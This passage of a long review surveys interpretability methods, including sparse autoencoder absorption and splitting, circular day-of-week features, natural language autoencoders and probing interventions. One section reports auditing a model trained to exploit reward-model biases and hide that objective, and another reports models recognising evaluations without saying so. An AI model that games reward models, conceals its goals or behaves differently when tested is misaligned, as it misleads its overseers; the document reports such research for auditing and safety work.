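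Adding these latents to the activations for unrelated word pairs raised the share of pairs that the probe assigned to each relation by similar amounts, 69 and 75 percentage points. Removing them from related pairs lowered the probe's preference for the correct relation by 0.18 standardised units for the more general word, but by 0.94 for the more specific one. Diera and Scherp conclude that the model encodes the first relation redundantly, across many features, and the second more compactly.

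The evidence for this difference is mixed. Removing the latents changed the probe's answer for 35% of pairs in the first case and 41% in the second, a much smaller gap than the fall in preference suggests. The experiments also measured every effect on the probe, not on the model's own predictions.

### When one latent becomes several

As a dictionary gets wider, several narrower latents often replace a general one, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, one dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet had a latent for San Francisco, while a larger one had latents for landmarks there, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio.

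Such a split is hard to judge without knowing what the general latent should have covered. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) therefore studied the first letter of words, which is indisputable for every word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and took the activation at that word. They used a logistic regression probe for each letter as the reference, then searched hundreds of Gemma Scope dictionaries for the latents that best matched each probe.

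One dictionary had two latents for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Chanin and colleagues detected such splits by sparse probing. They counted an added latent as part of a split if it raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. Adding a second latent raised F1 sharply for L but barely changed it for N, so one latent was enough for N.

A split like this does little harm, because both latents are easy to find and together they cover the letter. Two latents are more useful than one only if the researcher cares about capitals.

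### Latents with holes

Other latents unexpectedly failed to fire on some inputs that fit the pattern in their examples. One seemed to detect words that start with S and had an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model's score for "S" dropped sharply relative to the other letters. The drop disappeared when they removed the S direction from the latent before switching it off. They coined the term absorption for this.

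Absorption makes a latent misleading in a way that splitting does not, because the latent's strongest examples don't show that it fails to fire on some words it should. The probe reveals these failures because it was trained on labels for all the words.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues collected words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter were silent. They counted a word as a case of absorption if switching off one other latent had a much larger effect than switching off any other, and if that latent's direction was slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is

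number of absorbed words / number of words the probe correctly identifies.

If the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words that start with S, the main latents do not activate on 150 of them, and one dominant latent takes their place on 90 of those, the absorption rate is 9%. In the real dictionaries, average rates reached about 35% and were higher in dictionaries that were wider or had a lower L0. Absorption also occurred in dictionaries for a Qwen and a Llama model. No Gemma Scope dictionary matched the probe's F1.

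The measure probably misses some cases, such as words on which several latents together supply the first-letter information or the main latent fires weakly. But its thresholds were set by hand, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often it counts false cases. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to a later position and switching off latents at the word has little effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on the effect of switching off latents. It counts a word when the main latents are inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe's direction.

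### Why a sparsity penalty leads to absorption

Absorption does not require a badly trained SAE. Suppose feature 1 is "starts with S" and feature 2 is "is the word 'short'", so feature 2 occurs only together with feature 1. Their directions w₁ and w₂ are at right angles and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when present. Shi and colleagues describe a family of two-latent dictionaries for this case, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 controls the amount of absorption:

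z₁ = ReLU((w₁ − δw₂)·x), with decoder direction w₁

z₂ = ReLU(w₂·x), with decoder direction w₂ + δw₁

For an ordinary S word, x = w₁, so the latents are (1, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. For "short", x = w₁ + w₂, so the latents are (1 − δ, 1), and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂,

which is exact for every δ. The sum of the latents, however, is 2 − δ. At δ = 0, each latent matches its feature and the L1 penalty for "short" is proportional to 2. At δ = 1, the S latent is silent on "short" and the penalty is proportional to 1. Reconstruction error therefore gives no reason to avoid absorption, and the sparsity penalty gives a reason to move towards it.

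The second decoder direction gets longer as δ grows, but this doesn't fully explain the lower penalty. Even if each latent is multiplied by the length of its direction, the penalty for "short" falls from 2 to about 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small trained SAE. They generated activations from four features in 50 dimensions and gave the SAE four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

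### Features that need more than one direction

A group of similar latents can also come from a single feature that doesn't fit along one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for such features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can separate it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. For instance, latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location, and two breeds never occur together as the breed of one dog. A feature that can't be separated in either way is irreducible.

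Points on a circle are irreducible because their two coordinates depend on each other, however the axes are rotated. On the unit circle, for example, the vertical coordinate must be 0 when the horizontal one is 1, and must be 1 or −1 when the horizontal one is 0.

An SAE can represent a circle more sparsely with many latents spaced around it, used one at a time, than with a few perpendicular ones. Latents cannot be negative, so two are not enough to cover the circle. Perpendicular directions would take four latents, and most points would need two of them at once. With seven evenly spaced latents, neighbours are 51° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Irreducible features should therefore appear in a dictionary as clusters of similar directions.

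Engels and colleagues searched for them in three steps:

1. They grouped the latents of an SAE by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
2. For each group, they rebuilt the activations using only the latents in that group.
3. They plotted the rebuilt activations along their principal components and scored them on how hard they were to separate into independent or non-overlapping parts.

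In GPT-2, this clustering revealed circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century, each in calendar order. Out of about 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the automatic score. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Engels and colleagues found few other multidimensional features that they could interpret. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering missed them.

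They also compared the SAE plane found by clustering with one fitted by a supervised probe for the days. They edited the day in Mistral's activations for questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative result means a better edit. At layer 8, where both planes came from, the probe's plane did slightly better (−2.58, compared with −2.01). At layer 6, the probe's plane had almost no effect (0.03), while the SAE plane still worked (−2.32). In this case, clustering described the days more robustly than the supervised probe did, even though the researchers could label the days themselves.

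### A ring or seven separate states

A circle might also represent the times between one day and the next. Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very early" shifted Mistral's activation for a day slightly towards the previous day, and "very late" shifted it towards the next day. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, concluded from tests mainly on Llama-3.1-8B that the circle of weekdays consists of seven separate states. In sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", the hour moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by a similar amount. 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle.

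They then edited activations in prompts that ended just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation part of the way to a neighbouring day hardly changed the hour the model predicted. The difference between "late" and "early" has a part that lies outside the circle, and moving the activation equally far along that part changed the prediction by one or two hours. In ordinary web text, activations for the days formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

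The days of the week are arranged in a circle, but the positions between them don't seem to represent anything. A researcher who fits a smooth curve through a few points and treats the positions between them as meaningful adds distinctions that the network may not make. Seven similar latents may be a fair description of this feature, provided that the researcher also notes how they are arranged.

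### Does the division belong to the network?

A dictionary can split a feature even when the feature contains no finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others in which the data came from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. The correct dictionary has two latents, one for each cluster. Yet for a wide range of penalty weights, a dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two. The comparison assumed unlimited data, so more data would not have changed the result.

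The same researchers found a suspicious split in GPT-2 small. A simple yes-or-no property, the order of two names in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences, and these sets overlapped little and had no apparent meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play different roles in the model.

Dictionaries that are too narrow do the opposite and merge features that tend to occur together, a problem researchers call hedging. A single general latent is therefore not necessarily more accurate than several specific ones.

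To compare dictionaries of two widths, Leask and others took latents from the larger one that resembled nothing in the smaller one and added them to it. The reconstruction error fell by about 10%, so the larger dictionary contained information that the smaller one had missed. But the latents of larger dictionaries are not necessarily basic units either. The same group trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents, and it explained 55% of the variance using about four of its own latents per direction. A latent for Einstein, for instance, broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

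Matryoshka training reduces absorption by building a hierarchy into the dictionary. As Shi and colleagues point out, finding general and specific latents in such a dictionary is therefore not evidence that the network itself has that hierarchy.

### A theory that predicts the parent's return

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) work out what dictionaries of different widths should contain if a network has a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K of M atomic directions, and that these directions satisfy a version of the restricted isometry property, which makes it possible to recover the strength of each atom in an activation.

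A proof shows that if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K directions per input. A dictionary with fewer than M directions in total could describe them exactly only by using at least 2K directions on some inputs. Such a concise description is therefore hard to replace with a different one that is equally concise.

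Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than M, so the more useful result concerns incomplete ones. Put simply, a well-trained dictionary with m latents and the right sparsity recovers every atom i for which

pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M),

where pᵢ is how often atom i occurs, the atoms are ranked from most to least common, and C is a constant. As m grows, the sum on the right shrinks and the dictionary recovers more of the list. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, a dictionary of 4,096 latents is certain to recover only about 64 atoms, even with C = 1. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more.

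The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary should persist in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of five larger dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, while principal components fitted to the same collections shared at most 15%. These figures suggest more stability than the comparisons between random seeds did, but those comparisons used a stricter matching rule and different kinds of model.

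The theory's most surprising prediction is that a general latent can split as the dictionary grows, then return when it grows further. Suppose a network has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has only one latent for them, the best choice is a general direction that is active for every pet. If it has two, the best choice is one latent for "pet plus dog" and another for "pet plus cat", so no latent covers pets in general. With three, the dictionary can have a latent for each atom, including the general one for "pet".

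Peng and colleagues found an example of this in the Gemini model, for inputs that begin with "a". For each two-letter prefix, the table shows the share of inputs on which the best latent for "a" fired.

| Dictionary width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing cases, and their directions contained part of the "a" direction. At a width of 131,072, there were latents for the specific prefixes and for "a" in general.

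But the number of latents used per input also changed, from 32 in the two smaller dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every width, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from a sparsity limit that is too strict. If so, the method caused the missing "a" latent, and a researcher who suspects a similar split should try allowing more latents per input before training a wider dictionary.

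It is less clear that absorption would disappear in the same way. In the example with "short", both features always had strength 1, so the general latent could fall to exactly 0. If "short" sometimes had strength 2 while "starts with S" had strength 1, full absorption would require the general latent to be 1 − 2 = −1, but latents cannot be negative. The proof that general features return assumes that a specific feature is sometimes stronger than its parent, as in this case. It is unknown whether this assumption holds inside a language model.

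Chanin and colleagues' results from Gemma-2-2B suggest the opposite, since absorption was more common at a width of about 65,000 than at 16,000. The theory is consistent with this if both widths are intermediate, but it doesn't specify the width at which the general latent has to return, so the prediction is hard to refute. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested it on residual streams.

They also propose that similar directions among latents are a sign that a dictionary is still mixing atoms, because latents that share an ingredient, such as "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", have similar directions. Among the Gemini latents for prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at a width of about 33,000 to 0.008 at 131,072. But Engels and colleagues also used similar directions to find the days of the week. Training a wider and less strictly limited dictionary could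 help to tell the two cases apart. The similarity should fade if each latent contains the same general atom, but remain if the latents lie on a circle in a plane, because a plane cannot contain seven directions at right angles to one another.

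## Finding concepts that nobody had labelled

Sometimes researchers have no label to start from because they are trying to discover the concept itself. In their position paper on SAEs, Peng and colleagues argue that discovery methods are most valuable in this situation. They sorted published results by whether the researcher had to specify a concept at the start. SAEs had performed worse than probes and prompting on tasks where the concept was specified, including the detection and steering tests described earlier, but had done well on tasks where the goal was to find concepts, such as generating hypotheses from a collection of texts.

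Peng and colleagues explain that SAEs lose to simpler methods on known concepts because those methods already suit the task. A probe can use information that an SAE's reconstruction leaves out, and prompting works well because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

An unreliable latent is less of a problem for discovery than for detection. The "stop" latent in the earlier invented example would make a poor detector, because it missed most passages that contained the word. For discovery, it only has to lead the researcher to suspect that the word might matter. The researcher can then label every passage by whether it contains the word and test the idea without the latent.

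Peng and colleagues acknowledge that known concepts may matter more in practice, and that the division may be too neat, because SAEs have sometimes done well with known concepts too. They also drew the distinction after seeing the results, so it fits them but did not predict them. Researchers can test it on other cases by asking whether the dictionary found something that a simpler method would have missed.

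### Clues that give away a dataset's labels

To build training data for detecting harmful intent, Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca turned out to contain questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. A probe could have scored well by treating questions as harmless.

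Because the fault was in the data, the SAE could come from a different model than the one the team wanted to probe. Smith and colleagues suggest checking a dataset with a small model that has published SAEs before training anything on a larger model.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a different kind of fault in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent from a dictionary of a million appeared to fire on ungrammatical text and predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.76. It also fired on some sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, and many of these were in fact ungrammatical. They then had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. Native speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with only 13%, so some of the 25% may be mistakes by the language models.

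Measured against the majority votes, the single latent, a sparse probe on 128 latents and a logistic regression on the activations were about equally accurate. On just the mislabelled sentences, the latent did best and the logistic regression did worst. This makes sense, because the SAE learned the latent without seeing CoLA's labels and could not copy their errors. But the comparison also favours any classifier that agrees less with CoLA. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, then

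overall accuracy = 0.75 × accuracy on correctly labelled sentences + 0.25 × accuracy on mislabelled ones.

If two classifiers have the same overall accuracy, the one that is 30 points more accurate on the mislabelled sentences must be 10 points less accurate on the others.

A third case is the punctuation latent described earlier, which showed that many of the AI-written texts could be identified by their final full stop. Another latent, which responded to strings of numbers, picked out headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.782, although numbers have no obvious connection with him.

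However, an ordinary probe could have revealed much the same. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens from a general text collection and read the highest-scoring tokens, which were mostly punctuation. The logistic regression for CoLA also flagged sentences with wrong labels. Smith and colleagues expect this approach would have worked on their data too, but they are not sure they would have noticed the question marks with only linear probes.

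A dictionary still has the advantage of listing clues separately. If a probe gives question marks a weight of 3 and closing brackets a weight of 1, its highest-scoring examples will mostly contain question marks, and the researcher may never notice the brackets. A list of latents can show both, often with descriptions that someone has already published. In these cases, the dictionary mainly saved time. A probe was a workable alternative because the researchers already had labels for the two classes, though not for the clue.

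### Hypotheses about what predicts an outcome

The strongest evidence for the position paper's claim comes from a method called HypotheSAEs, developed by a team led by Rajiv Movva, who is also one of the paper's two lead authors. The method starts with a collection of texts and an outcome for each one, such as the number of clicks on a headline. It has three steps:

1. Convert each text into a single vector, called a text embedding, and train an SAE on these vectors.
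2. Select the latents that best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent by comparing texts where it is strong with texts where it is weak.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". Peng and colleagues report that the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than any alternative, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. One alternative asked a language model to propose hypotheses directly. Others used short word sequences or topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. Another skipped the SAE and selected coordinates of the embedding instead. Since only that step changed, the worse results suggest that the SAE was useful.

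Searching a long list of latents will turn up some that seem to predict the outcome just by chance. If a dictionary has 4,096 latents and none of them is related to the number of clicks, about 205 will still pass a significance test at the 5% level. The researcher therefore has to test the selected hypotheses on new texts. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies SAEs to social science research, likewise generates many hypotheses and includes a procedure for testing them. A hypothesis that passes still describes only a correlation. Headlines about protests might get more clicks because they appear during major news events, in which case adding the word "protest" to other headlines would not increase their clicks.

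Peng and colleagues list several similar projects. One compared two sizes of the language model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would", in historical texts. Another looked for what predicts which of two chatbot replies people choose. People chose toxic replies surprisingly often and tended to reject replies that stressed environmental sustainability.

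*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that HypotheSAEs generates hypotheses about a collection of texts rather than analysing how a model behaves. It uses the network to read the texts, so a successful hypothesis about headlines reveals little about the network. The position paper's other main example does concern a network. Lindsey and others examined Claude Haiku 3.5 as it completed a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active. The model then ended the line with "rabbit", which suggests that it had planned the rhyme. A latent that responded to all animals would have left this unclear.

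### An audit for a hidden objective

Finding out why a model misbehaves is a harder test, because the auditor may not know what kind of concept to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents this task in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The agents audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and others had trained to have a hidden objective. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's replies during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

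An auditor who talks to the model may notice chocolate in an unlikely recipe. But to succeed, the auditor also has to find the common cause of such odd behaviors, which is that the model has learned about the supposed biases of reward models and exploits them.

In an earlier study, Bricken and others gave an AI agent an SAE for this task. The agent could succeed only when the SAE's training text included the invented documents, so the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search that text.

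Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a new SAE on general text and tested agents with different combinations of tools. The SAE did not reliably help in any combination. In their reports, the agents cited latents for individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. Plain text search was far more effective when agents could search only the data from pretraining, the first stage of training. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from later stages and mostly looked there.

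This result is evidence against a broad reading of the position paper. The task was to find the concept, and the dictionary did not help. A dictionary can help find only the concepts it contains, and one trained on general text may have no latent for something the model learned from unusual documents.

Even when a dictionary contains the right latent, an auditor has to find it among many others. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods, gave an agent SAE latents for Llama 3.3 70B on 50 prompts. The initial list held the 50 strongest latents at each token, which would be 10,000 entries for a 200-token prompt. A language model then removed latents for grammar and other low-level properties, and dropped every token whose remaining latents did not form a coherent group. This filtering makes the list manageable but could also remove the entry the auditor needs.

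### Turning an activation into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to avoid the limits of a fixed list. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, says another motive was that people still have to interpret what an SAE produces.

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation x in place of one token's embedding and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that x came from, reads the description without seeing x and produces an estimate x̂. Training minimises the average of

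‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ = reconstructor(verbalizer(x)).

This is the same reconstruction error as an SAE's, but the information has to pass through a few hundred words instead of a few active latents.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer can't use the same gradient because choosing a word is a discrete step, so it learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from how it wrote at the start of this training.

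Untrained copies produced nonsense, because they had never received an activation in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at the end of a given text. The NLA explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this stage and 60–80% after reinforcement learning. The summaries also shaped the style of the NLA's descriptions and may have introduced biases that nobody has measured.

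A description can achieve a low loss without being true, or even readable. The two models could in principle develop a private code that hides information in word choice or punctuation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

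### How accurate the descriptions are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues devised five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain. NLA scores rose during training on all three Claude models they studied, although some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. These tests show that training makes the descriptions more informative, but not that NLAs beat other methods. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five.

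The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, the NLA described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage didn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly constant during training, while the quality of the writing declined.

The errors follow patterns that help a reader judge which claims to believe. Claims about a passage's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims.

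All this evidence concerns claims about the input text, which anyone can check. The claims that matter most in an audit are about the model's internal reasoning, which can't be compared with any text. One indirect check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same couplet with Opus 4.6 and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the NLA's description. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, but the edit succeeded only about half the time.

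### What the descriptions revealed

The NLAs' best discovery came from early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the coming reply and almost never any other.

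The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which independently confirmed the NLA's output. They had no reason to train a probe for "the user is really a Russian speaker" until that concept appeared in the output.

NLAs also produced evidence that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens in each reply from Opus 4.6 and flagged the reply if any description referred to an evaluation. This flagged more than 5% of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it might be in a test. The share of flagged replies rose when they steered the model towards representing its situation as a test and fell when they steered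 it away. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged.

These shares are useful for comparisons, but they don't measure how often the model suspects a test. Because one description out of 50 is enough to flag a reply, small error rates add up. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of replies by mistake. In ordinary coding conversations, the method flagged two of 50, and both turned out to be about designing evaluations. The method can also miss clear cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it flagged fewer replies than those in which the model openly said it suspected a test, because the 50 tokens rarely came from the relevant sentence.

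NLAs also did better than the SAE in the audit for a hidden objective. Agents with an NLA could find the common cause without access to the training data. They typically got the model to display one of its biases, then read the NLA's descriptions of the behaviour as a case of "known reward model biases". The NLA raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, but it didn't help those that could search only the pretraining data, where a simple search already worked well.

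The comparison with the SAE is somewhat uneven. The NLA's training text left out the invented documents, but both of its parts began as copies of the model that had learned from them, while the SAE did not. Auditors of a real model could also start an NLA from that model, so this advantage is legitimate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The result depends on the layer, too. An NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never reward models. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of biases that agents found.

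### A fixed dictionary or free text

An SAE describes every activation with the same list of latents, so it is easy to count how often a latent fires across a million texts or compare its strength in two groups. But if no latent matches a concept, the SAE has to approximate it with other latents or leave it out. An NLA can combine words in a new way for each activation, which probably explains why it could connect chocolate in a recipe with reward-model bias.

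Free text also has limits. With an NLA, nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, whereas a researcher can calculate exactly how a latent's activation arose, even if the latent's label is wrong. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it may draw conclusions that the original model never reached. It may also be unable to put some of the activation's information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor. A text description would also be a poor way to discover geometric structure, such as the days of the week lying on a circle.

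NLAs also take far more computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The verbalizer then writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for anything much longer. An SAE or a probe can process every token with a small fraction of the computation.

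The distinction between known and unknown concepts also applies to methods that produce text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer a researcher's questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" As with a probe, the researcher has to choose what to look for. The question can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether the model represented the user as Russian might just guess yes. An NLA receives no question, so if it mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence. Wording also affected the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, whose scores shifted by up to 10% when a question was rephrased.

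### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced another way to read activations as words, the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation from a middle layer into a list of tokens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it shows how much the numbers later in the network would change if those in the activation changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map for each layer. Its vocabulary is fixed, like a dictionary's, but its entries are tokens, so they already have names. The paper also reports that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

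Noisy positions can distort a plain average. If one derivative is 2, 3 and −20 at three positions, the average is −5, although two of the three values are positive. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weighting mostly discards groups that give poor readings. They found that the J++ lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

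### A shift towards practical tools

For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how they work together. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was finding it tractable to translate activations into text. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change at Google DeepMind, whose team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems directly.

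Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to any method's success. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so what they write is becoming a less reliable guide to that reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps. Models have also taken part in incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators want to know what a model was representing internally when it acted. They often can't specify the relevant concept in advance, so discovery methods are well suited to this work.

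Anthropic already runs some production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

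## Testing whether the network uses what was found

Probes and dictionaries can show that an activation contains some information, but not that the information affects the network's output. Belinkov points out that a probe is trained separately from the network it reads, and without regard to the network's own task. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a dictionary latent could likewise respond consistently to something and still have no function. Shi and colleagues place claims about a feature on a scale from its presence in the activations to an explanation of what the network computes. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of this scale, but a claim near the top requires an intervention, in which researchers change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

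### A property that was useless for the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made a property useless for a network's task and then checked whether a probe could still detect it. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help the network with the task. They call such a subset a control dataset.

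The researchers trained some networks on the control dataset and others on an equally large sample of the full collection. They then fitted probes for tense on separate sentences, some in the past tense and some in the present. For one recurrent network, the probe was 82.8% accurate after training on the control dataset and 82.9% accurate after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results. The probes' training and test sentences used different verbs and nouns, so memorised words don't explain the scores.

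Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy for tense fell to between 61% and 64%, but training on the control dataset still made little difference. The rules for detecting tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so a few present-tense sentences may have remained in the control dataset.

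Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. Each string started with "a" or "b", and a network had to decide whether two strings started with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted a "c" at a random later position, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Networks can evidently encode information that the task doesn't require, so a high probe score is not evidence that the network uses what the probe detects.

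### Removing a direction

A more direct test is to remove the information and see what the network can no longer do. If w is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then

x′ = x − (w·x)w

is the activation x without its component along w. Take x = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then w·x = 2.6, and

x′ = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08),

which has a dot product of 0 with w. The activation (4.2, 2.6) differs from x only along w, and it also becomes (1.44, −1.08), so later layers can't tell the two apart. The researcher puts x′ in place of x, runs the rest of the network and compares the output with the original.

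Removing one direction is often not enough because, as *Null It Out* (2020) explains, several directions can each reveal part of the same property. Suppose the positive examples centre on (1, 1), the negative ones on (0, 0), and a probe relies on the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves the centres at (0, 1) and (0, 0), so a new probe can use the second. Iterative nullspace projection therefore fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what remains until new probes do hardly better than always guessing the most common class.

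Removing the difference between the class means can be quicker. In this example the difference points along (1, 1), and removing it moves both centres to (0, 0) in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the two approaches on gender in word embeddings. Removing the mean difference once hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

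### What BERT needed to predict words

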